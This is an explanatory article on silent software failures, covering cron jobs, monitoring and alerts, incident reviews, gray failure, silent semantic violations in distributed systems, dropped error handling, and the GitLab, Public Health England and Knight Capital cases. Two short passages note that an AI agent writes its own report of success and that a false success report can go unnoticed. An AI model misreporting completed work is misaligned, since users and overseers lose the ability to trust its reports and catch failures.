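# Silent failures in production software and the incident reviews meant to catch them

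## How software failures are normally noticed

Production software is software that people currently rely on, such as a web shop, the database behind it, and the jobs that bill customers overnight. All of it fails occasionally, and engineers keep it usable mostly by noticing failures quickly and repairing them. Afterwards they hold an incident review, a structured inquiry into what happened, why, and what should change. A silent failure doesn't start this process because no signal of it reaches anyone who could act.

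Suppose a small company's server runs a script every night that copies the customer database to a second location. The script's last line emails "backup complete" to the administrator. She reads these emails for a month, then has her mail program file them in a folder. In March, a colleague moves everything to a new server and forgets to carry over the schedule, so the script never runs again. The emails stop, but no error message appears, because only the script itself reported on the backup. In June, a disk fails, and the administrator finds that her newest copy is three months old.

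Linux machines usually schedule jobs with cron, a small program that starts other programs at set times. According to the manual page by Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, *cron(8)* (2013), cron mails any output of a job to the job's owner. A job that never starts has no output, so its owner gets no mail, just as when a job runs perfectly and prints nothing. Davidovič, in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter in the 2016 edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, adds that standard cron does not track a job after launching it, and that neither the scheduler nor its jobs can run if the machine is down. Google built its own cron for whole data centres, which does track launches. When in doubt, it skips a launch rather than risk launching twice, because people can recover more easily from a skipped launch than from a double one, such as a newsletter sent twice. That seems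 sensible, but it depends on the owner learning of the skip, so Davidovič tells owners to monitor their jobs.

### Fault, error and failure

In everyday speech, "bug", "error" and "failure" mean roughly the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard definitions that distinguish them.

Suppose a web shop gives ten per cent off orders of 100 items or more, but the programmer who wrote the discount rule typed "more than 100" instead of "100 or more". That mistake in the code is the **fault**. It can do no harm for months, since orders for 40 or 250 items are still priced correctly. Avižienis and colleagues call the fault dormant during that time.

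Then a customer puts exactly 100 mugs in the basket, at 5 euros each. The program applies its rule, finds no discount due, and stores a total of 500 euros instead of the correct 450. The wrong number in memory is the **error**, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Nobody outside the program has seen it yet. If the customer changes the order to 120 mugs, the program recalculates the total and overwrites the wrong number, so the error never causes a failure.

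If she checks out with 100, the shop sends her an invoice for 500 euros. This departure from correct service is the **failure**. It can affect other systems too. When her company's bookkeeping program reads the invoice, the shop's failure is an external fault for that program. It causes an error in the accounts and perhaps, some months later, a wrong tax return.

In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a service that meets its specification can still be incorrect, and so fail, if the specification describes the system's purpose badly. If the shop had advertised "100 or more" but written "more than 100" in its internal rules, the program would have followed its specification and still overcharged the customer by 50 euros.

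In the mug invoice example, the program did correct arithmetic on a wrong rule, and nothing crashed. Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected if a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent if it is present but undetected. They similarly divide failures into signalled and unsignalled ones. The invoice error was latent and led to an unsignalled failure. Signals come from checks that people build into the system, and a check can also go wrong, by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss of service.

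Programmers also use "error" to mean the message on the screen. A clearer name for the message is "error signal", which covers anything that marks an operation as failed, such as a crash, an error code, a timeout or an alert. A system can have many errors without emitting any error signals.

The discount fault does the least harm if it is found before any customer meets it. A **test** runs software on chosen input and compares the result with the one the test's author expects. Tests with 40 and 250 items would pass. Only a test with 100 items would expose the fault, and the programmer who typed "more than" may well not think to write one. So some faults reach production, where engineers depend on other methods to find them.

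### From an error to a review

On another night, the same shop's database stops accepting connections. This is the kind of failure that the usual arrangements handle well.

The ordering program tries to look up a customer's address but can't connect to the database. Its author foresaw this and wrote a check for it. In some programming languages, the failed operation produces a return code, a number that indicates whether the operation worked. In others, it raises an exception, which interrupts the program's normal course until other code handles it. Either way, the program receives an explicit error signal. It stops processing the order and sends the customer's browser status code 500, which means the request failed on the server's side, instead of 200, which means it succeeded.

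The program also writes a line to its **log**, a running record of events and when they happened. The line might read "02:14:07 could not connect to database", but nobody is reading the log at that hour.

A **monitor** reads data from running software and turns it into figures that people and other programs can follow, such as requests per second, failures per minute, and time per request. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* distinguishes white-box monitoring, which uses data from inside a system (its logs and internal counters), from black-box monitoring, which tests the service from outside as a user would. Google advises teams that can measure only four things to measure how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter in a later book, names numerical metrics and structured logs as the data best suited to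 monitoring. In the shop's case, the count of failed requests rises sharply within a minute.

A rule sends an **alert**, a notification for a human to read, when that count passes a threshold, such as two per cent of all requests over five minutes. Google sorts alerts by where they go. A ticket waits in a queue, an email alert waits in an inbox, and a page goes to the pager or phone of the engineer on call, whose turn it is to respond at any hour.

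The engineer gets up, looks at the figures and decides that the problem is real. She declares an incident, which in most companies means opening a shared channel, calling in whoever knows the database and posting a notice for customers. They restart the database and orders go through again.

Engineers hold an **incident review**, or postmortem, a few days later. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes it as a written record of the incident, its impact, what people did to limit or end it, its causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Google's training example, which Medrano Llama (2022) reproduces in conference slides, covers a Shakespeare search service that was down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet, when very high load coincided with a resource leak in failed searches. The document opens with the date, the authors, a one-sentence summary, and an estimate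 of 1.21 billion lost queries. Many companies make these reviews blameless so that people can describe their own mistakes without fear of punishment.

Each step in this sequence depends on the one before it. If the programmer writes no check, the program has nothing to log. If the program catches the exception and returns code 200 with an empty page, the monitor counts a success. If nobody collects a figure, no threshold can trigger on it. Google's monitoring chapter lists a success code sent with the wrong content as one kind of failed request. Counting 500s will catch requests that failed completely, but according to Google, only end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system the way a user does, can detect wrong content.

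An alert also helps only if someone has enough attention left to read it. At Google, the team running Bigtable, the company's large internal data store, had set its alerts on the service's average speed, which was skewed by the slowest five per cent of requests. The team received so many emails and pages that it spent its days sorting them and often missed the problems that did affect users. It temporarily loosened its performance target and switched off the email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying slowness.

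At GitLab, a company that hosts programmers' code and project records, an automatic warning about failed backups never reached anyone. Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair the standby database accidentally deleted the data directory on the main database server. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but about 300 gigabytes had already gone. The standby's data had been wiped as part of the repair, so the team looked for the daily backups and found the storage empty. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why. The backup job had been using version 9.2 of its copying program on a version 9.6 database, and the mismatch made the program stop with an error. Unlike the small company's script, this job did start and detect a problem. The scheduler sent an email about the error, but the receiving mail server rejected the message because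 it lacked the required sender authentication.

Most of the data survived because an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier to test something unrelated. The site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab estimated that it permanently lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Engineers use two durations to describe such events. **Time to detect** runs from the start of a failure until somebody knows of it. **Time to repair** runs from then until correct service is back, although some teams start that clock at the failure itself. On the definitions used here, the two add up to the whole length of the failure:

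duration of failure = time to detect + time to repair

Detecting the deleted database took a second or two, and repairing it took nearly all of the 18 hours. The broken backups took much longer to detect than to repair, since the fix was to run the right version of a program. GitLab gives no date for the first failed run, but its system automatically removed backups older than a set retention period, so an empty store suggests that the job had been failing for longer than that period or had never worked in that setup.

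Monitoring can detect some failures very quickly. A service with a promised uptime of 99.9 per cent a year may be down for about nine hours in total, and Google considers it probably unnecessary to probe such a service for a success code more than once or twice a minute. A failure that the probe can detect is therefore found within a minute or so, a small fraction of the nine hours. A failure that still returns the success code can go undetected by the probe indefinitely. Medrano Llama mentions mean time to detection as a figure that a team can calculate from many outages, but that mean excludes any failure that nobody has found, however long it has been running.

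Reviews also depend on somebody already knowing about the failure. Google lists common triggers for a review: downtime or degradation that users can see, any loss of data, an intervention by the engineer on call, a repair that took too long, and a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person discovered the incident manually. Anyone with a stake in an event may also ask for a review. The trigger for monitoring failures is useful because it makes a team ask why no alert arrived, but it applies only once a person has found the problem. GitLab's engineers, for example, wrote their account of the failed backups because they had gone looking for a backup after a database was deleted.

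The same sequence now also has to cover **AI agents**, a newer sort of program. An agent is a language model, a system trained to produce text, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and changing the state of other systems. For example, when a customer asks for a refund on a train ticket, the agent looks up the booking, sends a cancellation to the railway's system and writes back that the refund is on its way. Each tool call can return an error code, and a log can record it, as with any other software. But the model composes the closing message, so, like the "backup complete" email, it comes from the same program whose work is in question. Somebody has to look at the booking to know whether the railway cancelled the ticket.

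## What makes a failure silent

These three failures went unnoticed for different reasons. The small company's backup script never started, the shop had no check that would catch the wrong total on the 500-euro invoice, and a mail server rejected GitLab's warning email about its backup job.

For Avižienis and colleagues, a failure is signalled if the system detects it and sends out a warning. By that test the script and the invoice were unsignalled, but GitLab's job did send a warning. To the engineers looking for a backup that night, an undelivered warning was worth no more than none at all. A practical definition therefore has to follow the signal to its destination:

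A **silent failure** is a failure for which no error signal reaches anyone who can act on it when and where it occurs.

"Failure" has the meaning given earlier, so a wrong number in memory that the program overwrites doesn't qualify. Acting on a failure means restoring correct service, which either a program or a person can do. If a router moves traffic to a second cable when the first one breaks, the failure isn't silent, even if no engineer notices. Because the definition specifies time and place, a failure discovered late still counts as silent. The administrator learned that her backups had stopped only when a disk died three months later.

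Older writing uses "silent failure" in a different sense. Avižienis and colleagues use the term for a failure in which a system delivers no service, such as when a machine stops sending messages. This kind of failure is often easy to notice, because a monitor checking for messages every few seconds will soon detect that they have stopped.

### Stopped, slow, partial and gray

The easiest failures to handle are those in which a component stops. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes an ideal processor that halts on any internal failure before the effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) specifies that other processors of this kind can detect the halt. Real systems approximate this **fail-stop** behaviour with heartbeats, short messages that a component sends at regular intervals to show it is running. When the heartbeats stop, another program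 restarts the component or moves its work elsewhere.

**Fail-slow** hardware works, but more slowly than expected. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) reports that vibration can cut a disk's throughput by three orders of magnitude, to 100 kilobytes per second. A machine with such a disk can still send its heartbeats on time, so the failure is silent unless somebody measures speed. In a **partial failure**, some functions fail while others keep working, as in a web shop where customers can browse but can't pay.

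All these terms describe what the failing component does, but **gray failure** is defined by who notices the failure. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) developed the idea from incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). In one incident, a virtual machine had severe network trouble after Azure moved it. The program monitoring it received its heartbeats through an agent on the same physical host, over a local connection that didn't use the external network. The heartbeats kept arriving, so the program recorded the machine as healthy except when the customer rebooted it. In incidents of this type, repair doesn't begin until a user complains.

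Huang and colleagues turn this into a simple model. A system contains an observer, which gathers information about whether the system is failing, and a reactor, which starts repairs on the basis of the observer's findings. Outside it are the applications, meaning any program, person or other system that uses it. Let S be the observer's verdict and A_i the verdict of application number i, each either good or bad. The system has a gray failure when

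S = good, and A_i = bad for at least one i.

"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" calls the underlying condition **differential observability**, meaning that two observers of the same system disagree about its health. Each observer can judge the system healthy or unhealthy, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Application's verdict: good | Application's verdict: bad |
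|---|---|---|
| **Observer's verdict: good** | No failure, or a fault without visible effects so far | Gray failure: users suffer and no repair starts |
| **Observer's verdict: bad** | Early warning: repair starts before users suffer (or a false alarm) | Crash or other open failure: both agree and repair starts |

A system can move through the table over time. A program with a memory leak keeps claiming memory without releasing it, which has no visible effect at first. Later, users find the program slow while the observer still receives its heartbeats. The two verdicts agree again only when the machine runs out of memory and crashes.

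Redundancy, the usual protection against crashes, can make gray failures worse. Suppose a data centre has n core switches, the devices that carry traffic between its servers, and one of them randomly drops data without stopping. The routing software doesn't treat it as broken, so it keeps sending traffic through it. To answer one customer, a front-end server sends requests to m other servers and has to wait for nearly all of them. The chance that at least one request crosses the bad switch is

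1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m.

With 4 switches and 20 requests, the chance is 99.7 per cent. When m is large, almost every customer's request depends on every switch, so each added switch is one more device that can delay almost everyone. Huang and colleagues conclude that extra redundancy can lower availability. Their conclusion requires m to be large compared with n; with 40 switches and 20 requests, the chance falls to about 40 per cent.

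A gray failure is silent as long as none of the people who know about it can restore the service. It stops being silent when a customer's complaint reaches an engineer who can fix it, even if the failure detector still reports that the system is healthy.

Some silent failures aren't gray. Kafka, a system that passes streams of messages between programs, guarantees that when it confirms a message, at least a set number of machines have stored it. In one failure, the machine in charge lost that role and then regained it, and some messages disappeared even though the sender had received error-free replies. The sender's verdict was good, and presumably so was the verdict of any observer that relied on heartbeats or error codes. This puts the loss in the top left cell, which Huang and colleagues describe as no failure at all, so a definition based only on verdicts leaves out failures that nobody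 has noticed yet. An AI agent's false report of success belongs in the same cell if the user believes it.

### Broken promises

The Kafka case comes from Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*. A distributed system spreads its work over many machines. Its semantics are the guarantees about each operation's output, the state it leaves behind and the results of later operations. In a **silent semantic violation**, the system breaks one of these guarantees but keeps running without reporting an error.

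Lou and colleagues distinguish silent semantic violations from neighbouring types of failure by what it takes to notice them. Missing heartbeats reveal a fail-stop failure. Exceptions and timeouts can reveal slow, partial and gray failures, and a monitor can watch for those signals without knowing what the system is for. Recognising a silent semantic violation requires knowing what the operation was supposed to do. The boundary with gray failure isn't settled, though. Huang and Li (2024), in a talk also called *Gray Failure*, list silent corruption, in which data is wrong and nothing reports it, among its symptoms.

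One of the cases that Lou and colleagues describe involves ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs on many machines keep track of small shared facts, such as which of them are running. It stores these facts in records called znodes, or nodes for short. A program opens a session with ZooKeeper and can then create an ephemeral node, which, according to Apache ZooKeeper's *ZooKeeper Programmer's Guide*, exists only as long as that session is active. Other programs can therefore take the node as a sign that its creator is alive. The promise broke like this:

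1. A Kafka consumer, a program that reads messages, opens a session and registers itself with an ephemeral node.
2. The consumer crashes, and ZooKeeper begins to close its session.
3. ZooKeeper deletes the session's ephemeral nodes.
4. Before ZooKeeper removes the session itself, it handles one more request from that session, to create an ephemeral node. The session still exists, so ZooKeeper creates the node.
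5. ZooKeeper removes the session. The new node now belongs to a session that no longer exists, and the step that should have deleted it is already over.
6. Other Kafka programs look up the consumer, find the leftover node and keep trying to connect to a program that crashed.

ZooKeeper answered every request normally. The Kafka programs could detect failed connections, but these suggested a fault in the consumer rather than in ZooKeeper.

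*ZOOKEEPER 1496*, an Apache ZooKeeper bug report from June 2012, includes timestamps for a closely related bug. A server began closing a session at 13:10:18 and began processing a create request from the same session about one second later. The node created by that request still existed at 16:07, nearly three hours after the session had ended. This node was the lock that determined which of two file system servers was in charge, and a leftover lock of this kind can prevent the standby server from taking over.

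Both cases are race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two overlapping operations. Lou and colleagues found that a missing step in an error handler, two updates in the wrong order, and a change to a server's clock each broke the same guarantee. Fixing one fault therefore did not ensure that ephemeral nodes would disappear when they should.

### How common such failures are

Lou and colleagues took their cases from the public bug trackers of nine widely used systems: Cassandra, CephFS, ElasticSearch, HBase, HDFS, Kafka, Mesos, MongoDB and ZooKeeper. They randomly sampled 1,922 tickets for resolved bugs that were in server components and had a priority above "minor". After discarding tickets that didn't describe a real failure, such as problems found in internal testing, they had 747 potential production failures. They then removed crashes and everything else with a clear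 error signal, which left 268 silent semantic violations. They studied 109 of these in depth, preferring tickets with enough information and discussion.

Silent violations, which give no clear error signal, made up 39 per cent of the sampled failures on average across the nine systems, ranging from 20 per cent in MongoDB to 57 per cent in ElasticSearch. Their share of all the tickets combined was lower, at 36 per cent (268 of 747), because Lou and colleagues kept sampling systems where they found few silent violations, so those systems contributed more tickets.

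One possible reason for MongoDB's low share of silent failures is that its developers leave many assertions switched on in production. An assertion stops the program when a condition that should always hold doesn't, which turns a silent violation into a crash. Some users did get crashes after upgrading, and the developers preferred to fix the underlying bugs rather than switch all the checks off. This is only weak evidence, because MongoDB is one of nine systems that differ in many other ways.

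Developers gave 45 per cent of the silent violations studied one of the two highest priorities. They assigned the second-highest, which covers severe consequences such as data loss, to 24 per cent of these violations, compared with 8 per cent of all sampled failures.

Of the studied failures, 68 per cent broke promises that dated from the first stable release, even though about 90 per cent of the failures came more than two years after a system's first release. Some came from bugs that developers introduced when they rewrote old code, some from new features that interacted badly with old code, and some from old faults that unusual conditions exposed. The clock fault in ZooKeeper was there for six years before anyone found it. Lou and colleagues did not count how many promises of each age existed, so we can't tell from these figures whether an old promise is more likely to break than a new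 one.

In 73 per cent of the cases, at least one existing test covered the violated promise. HDFS, a file system that spreads files over many machines, once reported the wrong length for files in snapshots of encrypted folders. A test already checked file lengths in snapshots, but not with encryption. Adding one line from other tests in the same collection would have exposed the bug. The web shop's tests missed the discount fault in the same way.

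Timing also explains why some failures are silent. In 40 per cent of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. HDFS, for instance, is supposed to spread the copies of a file's data over different racks so that losing one rack doesn't destroy them all. In one case it did this when it first stored the data, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on the same rack. A check made when the data was first stored would have passed. But in 74 per cent of cases a single component had enough information to detect the violation, which helped motivate Oathkeeper, a checking tool that Lou and colleagues built.

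In all 34 cases where users said clearly how they had noticed the failure, they noticed it through a side effect. About a third saw errors in other requests. The rest saw something odd in logs, in files or in the performance of other tasks. Users of the database Cassandra found markers for deleted data in a table from which they had never deleted anything, and they cancelled a migration just in time. "We were quite lucky", one of them wrote. The result is less surprising given that Lou and colleagues had already excluded failures with a clear error signal, which left users few other ways to notice.

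They also admit a survival bias, since every case in the study is one that somebody eventually found. Users don't watch their systems constantly, and when they do look, they may look in the wrong place. The 39 per cent is therefore a share of reported failures. The share of all failures is probably higher, since people presumably report crashes more reliably than wrong answers, which they may not notice. But a server that crashes and works again after a restart may never get a ticket either, so counting tickets can't establish the true share.

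### Hard cases

**An error that a program logs where nobody reads** is a silent failure under the definition used here, until someone opens the log. Lou and colleagues would probably disagree, since they describe the system in a silent violation as unaware of its misbehaviour, and a program that logs its own error has detected it. The case is common. Huang and Li show a ZooKeeper server that catches an error while talking to the server in charge, writes a warning to its own log and closes the connection. They explain that a component has a reason to handle another component's errors but may have none to report them, so the evidence stays in the log of the component that caught the error. Under the broader definition, whether a failure is silent depends partly on whether people read the logs. That seems acceptable, because the damage depends on this too. It is still useful to record whether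 the signal was missing or went undelivered, since the first calls for a new check and the second for a better way to get the signal to someone.

A failure can stay silent even when it triggers an alert, if the alert goes to the wrong team. Azure runs virtual machines on one group of computers and keeps their disks on another. If the storage fails, a virtual machine can lose its disk and crash. The computing side's failure detector may then attribute the crash to a computing fault and alert the computing team. The storage failure stays silent until someone who can repair it hears of it, which may take only minutes if the computing team recognises the mistake and forwards the alert. Huang and colleagues report worse cases, in which teams blamed one another because none had clear evidence of the cause.

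In 13 per cent of the cases that Lou and colleagues studied, the violated promise was not documented. In the database HBase, for example, one server was handling a section of a table while the system's directory listed a different server for it. Nobody had documented that the directory must match the server actually in use, but the directory is useless if it doesn't. Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure by what the system is for. They accept that this makes some failures "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise them only by their consequences.

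Not every disappointed expectation counts as a failure, though. The administrator might have expected cron to report that a job had gone missing from the schedule, but cron never had that feature, so it did not fail. The company's backup arrangement did fail, since its purpose was beyond dispute. Writing promises down doesn't make them safe either, since the other 87 per cent were in manuals, interface descriptions or settings. Lou and colleagues point out that people write manuals for other people, and a program can't check itself against them.

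**A wrong result that does no harm.** If the shop's customer throws the 500-euro invoice away and cancels her order, the shop has failed silently and harmlessly. Under the definition, any departure from correct service is a failure, whether or not it causes damage. Lou and colleagues also count a MongoDB case in which the database exceeded the limit users had set for its cache, a store of recently used data, before performance suffered. Counting such cases makes sense because the next one may do harm. Alerting on all of them might not, as Google's Bigtable team learned from its flood of emails. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by severity, which allows a team to record a harmless one without alerting anyone.

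### Silent to whom?

Several of these cases suggest that whether a failure is silent always depends on who is observing it. A failure can be obvious to a customer and invisible to the operator. It can also be noticeable in one application but not another, since a switch that drops data affects a program that sends hundreds of requests at once far more than one that sends a single request now and then. Even within one service, a failure may show up on only some of the machines. In May 2022, an Apache ZooKeeper user reported that one of three servers still listed an ephemeral node that the other two did not.

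In an earlier case, Apache ZooKeeper's 2018 *Ephemeral node not deleted after session is gone*, one diagnostic command listed a session as connected, but the person who reported the problem took another command's output to mean that the session had expired. The logs contained no record of the expiry. On this view, calling a failure "silent" is incomplete without saying to whom.

The definition by Lou and colleagues, however, mentions no observer. It counts a failure as silent if the system violates a guarantee, keeps running and gives no explicit error signal. Anyone with a complete record of the run could confirm all of that afterwards. Kafka's lost messages were lost whether or not anyone had counted them. A purely relative view also makes it easy to excuse almost any failure as not silent, by finding a log that recorded it or a customer who noticed it.

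Sometimes no single observer is well placed to detect a failure. Huang and colleagues call a gray failure extrinsic if the observer works badly, in which case fixing the observer would solve the problem. They call it intrinsic if each component has a view of only part of the system, so that the failure may be silent to every component and can be detected only by combining many partial views.

The two positions conflict less if failure and silence are treated as separate questions. A system has failed if its behavior differed from what it was supposed to do, even if nobody noticed. Whether that failure was silent depends on who received a signal. Lou and colleagues come close to this distinction when they remark that a system's violations would be observable if it had only a few operations, all thoroughly checked.

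Silence is relative to the observer, and the definition used here counts only observers who can restore the service. In the Azure incident, the customer knew that something was wrong and rebooted the machine, which didn't help. Only Azure's engineers could repair the network, so the failure was silent until someone told them. An awkward consequence of this definition is that if a program has been abandoned and nobody can repair it, all its lasting failures count as silent, even when it displays error messages.

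## Why errors go unreported in code, operations and hardware

An error signal can get lost anywhere between the failed operation and the person who could repair it. In software, a programmer has often removed it on purpose, for a reason that seemed good at the time.

### Errors that code hides

Suppose the web shop charges postage by weight and looks the weights up in its catalogue, a separate database. One day somebody adds a gift voucher to the catalogue and leaves the weight blank. Customers who buy the voucher get an error page, so a programmer changes the code to treat such items as weightless:

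```
function weight_of(item):
    try:
        return catalogue.get_weight(item)
    catch any exception:
        return 0

function postage(order):
    total = 0
    for each item in order:
        total = total + weight_of(item)
    return 4 + 2 * total      // in euros, with weights in kilograms
```

If the line under "try" raises an exception, the program jumps to the line under "catch", called the handler. Vouchers now sell without trouble. Some weeks later the catalogue is overloaded just as a customer buys an oak table that weighs 30 kilograms:

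1. The catalogue doesn't answer in time, and `get_weight` raises a timeout exception. This is a correct error signal.
2. The handler accepts any exception, so it discards this one too and returns 0.
3. The `postage` function receives the number 0, which looks exactly like the weight of a voucher.
4. The customer pays 4 euros for postage instead of 64, and the server sends status code 200.
5. The monitor counts a successful request.

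The fault is the handler that catches every exception, the error is the 0 in memory, and the failure is the wrong postage. The shop may find out when the carrier's bill arrives at the end of the month. Without the handler, the exception would have stopped the calculation, the customer would have seen an error page, and the monitor would have counted a failed request.

A default value can also corrupt results without raising an exception. Some programs fill blank cells with 0 when they import a table, and every later calculation treats those zeros as measurements. If a thermometer records 20 degrees, 22 degrees and a blank, the average comes out as 14 instead of 21.

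In languages that report errors through return codes, a program ignores an error unless the programmer writes code to check for it. In C, for example, the function that writes data to a file returns the number of bytes written, or −1 if it failed. A program that doesn't check this value will continue after the disk fills up as though the file were complete.

A **fallback** is a second way of doing a job when the first one fails. Suppose a shop keeps a copy of its catalogue on another machine and reads from the copy whenever the main catalogue doesn't respond. Customers notice nothing, as intended. But unless the program reports the switch, the engineers don't know that only one working catalogue is left. Say each machine breaks down once a year on average, independently of the other. If the engineers take an hour to repair the main catalogue, the copy has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of breaking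 down in that time. If nobody notices the loss for three months, the chance is 1 − e^(−1/4), or about 22 per cent.

An error's cause can also get lost as the error passes from one layer of software to the next. A storage program reports "disk 3 full", the database turns this into "write failed", and the customer sees "Something went wrong, please try again". Trying again doesn't help, and the support staff can't tell from the complaint which team to call. A language model that rewords a tool's error message for a user can lose the cause in the same way. Customers have no use for disk numbers, so a vague message on the screen is fine as long as some layer keeps the original where engineers will look.

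### From a dropped error to an outage

Examples like these don't show how much dropped errors matter in practice. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 randomly sampled failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce (which splits large calculations over many machines) and Redis (a database that keeps its data in memory). They called 48 of them catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data.

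In 92 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the software received an explicit signal of a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. This happened in only 25 per cent of the other failures. Part of this gap is to be expected, because these systems are designed to survive the loss of a component, so an error usually has to get past the code meant to contain it before it can bring down the whole system.

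| What went wrong in the error handling | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error, or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut down the whole cluster on too broad a class of exceptions | 8% |
| It was unfinished, with a "TODO" comment | 2% |
| Another mistake that running the handler once in a test would have exposed | 23% |
| A complex mistake in a situation the developers hadn't foreseen | 34% |
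| Nothing; the cause lay elsewhere | 8% |

One failure in the top row happened in HBase, which splits a section of a table in two once it grows past a certain size. The program had already removed the old section from its directory when an unreliable file system caused an exception. The handler only wrote "split failed" to the log. The directory now listed neither the old section nor its replacements, so users lost access to the data. The developers fixed the handler by making it retry the split.

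Such a sequence often ends in a failure that is easy to notice. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 17 ended with programs stopping unexpectedly, 9 with a system that hung and 2 with severe slowness. Most of the others involved lost data, which may take longer to notice. But a failure counts as catastrophic only if users lose access or data, which favours noticeable outcomes. Of the 44 failures in the whole sample that showed up as incorrect results, Yuan and colleagues classed only one as catastrophic. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how dropped errors cause outages than of how often they lead to wrong answers that nobody reports.

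In all but one case, the developers' code checked for the error, partly because the Java compiler makes programmers catch certain exceptions. The developers had also logged nearly all the errors that they then ignored. But when Yuan and colleagues reproduced 73 of the 198 failures with a minimal workload, the median failure produced 824 log messages, most of them routine, and an operator would have had to find the relevant line among them.

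Yuan and colleagues wrote Aspirator, a program that checks code without running it, to see how common the simplest mistakes are. It flags error handlers that are empty, only write to the log, contain a "TODO" comment, or shut everything down on a broad class of exceptions. In nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 instances of bad practice, along with 115 false alarms. The team reported 171 of the findings to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

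The replies and the code comments show why programmers drop errors. Some didn't consider the errors important. "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception", one developer wrote. Others were sure that an error couldn't happen. An empty handler in HBase had the comment "Will never happen", but the exception could occur when a very large number overflowed, and ignoring it could have lost data. A CloudStack programmer who had no idea what to do wrote, "Why this can happen? Ask God not me." Deadlines are another reason. When Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on its own code, they found five empty handlers, which they had added only to make the program compile.

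They concede that their sample is skewed, because an error that a program handles correctly never becomes a ticket. So the 92 per cent doesn't mean that most error handling is bad. The figure also comes from only 48 failures, 21 of them in HBase.

### Lost records at Public Health England

An organisation can lose an error signal even when its programmers have made no mistake as careless as leaving an error handler empty. In autumn 2020, England counted COVID-19 cases through a chain of automated steps. According to BreakingNews.ie, Public Health England (PHE), the agency in charge of the figures, pulled laboratory results into Excel templates and uploaded them to a central system. The results then went to NHS Test and Trace, whose staff asked infected people whom they had met.

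As testing increased, the files grew. Public Health England (PHE) discovered overnight on Friday 2 October that 15,841 positive cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the published daily figures, according to its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020). Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told Parliament in his *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments* that the contact tracers hadn't received these cases either, and blamed a failure in the automated transfer of files.

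Accounts of the technical fault differ slightly. PHE told reporters that an Excel file had "maxed out" during an automated process, and Hancock spoke of a maximum file size. Researchers who later studied the incident wrote that the spreadsheet cut off the records beyond its row limit. In either case, the process kept running even though later steps received less data than the laboratories had sent.

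Nobody noticed the error for a week. The published number of cases was too low but believable, and nobody knew in advance what it should have been. The 15,841 people missing from the count had no grounds to complain, because they had all received their test results on time. Tracers hadn't called their contacts, but those contacts didn't know they had been exposed and so didn't expect a call. The laboratories knew how many positive results they had sent, and the central system held the number that had arrived. Comparing the two would have exposed the loss on the first day.

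PHE fixed the problem by splitting the data into smaller files. Hancock said that by the following Monday the tracers had reached 51 per cent of the people affected. He had decided in July to replace the old system, and the government had awarded contracts for a new one in August, so the government already knew the old system was weak.

In Parallel Parliament's debate transcript *Monday 5th October 2020*, an MP asks Hancock to publish the flow charts of the process. Hancock replies that a maximum file size wouldn't necessarily have appeared on such a chart. He was probably right, because a flow chart shows where data goes, and the person drawing it has little reason to note how many rows can be transferred from a laboratory to a database.

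The delay may have cost lives. Some areas had, by chance, lost more cases than others, so Fetzer and Graeber compared how the epidemic then developed across them. Their working paper, *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, links the late tracing to more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University, in NCRC's *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, considered the evidence strong but noted that the areas may have differed in other, unmeasured ways. In the journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), Fetzer and Graeber describe their evidence as close to that of a randomised trial. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but the exact totals depend on the assumption that chance alone decided which areas lost the most cases.

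### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

For a week, nobody at Public Health England (PHE) seems to have received any sign that cases were missing. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, received 97 emails about its problem before any serious damage occurred. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports these details about Knight. It is a settlement order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, and Knight neither admitted nor denied its findings.

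Knight used a program called SMARS to send its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. SMARS divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and kept sending these until it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had stopped using one SMARS function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded. Power Peg needed that count to stop sending orders at the right point, but Knight didn't retest it after the move because nobody was using it.

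In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a trading programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the same flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, another of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of employees. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and the employees generally didn't review them.

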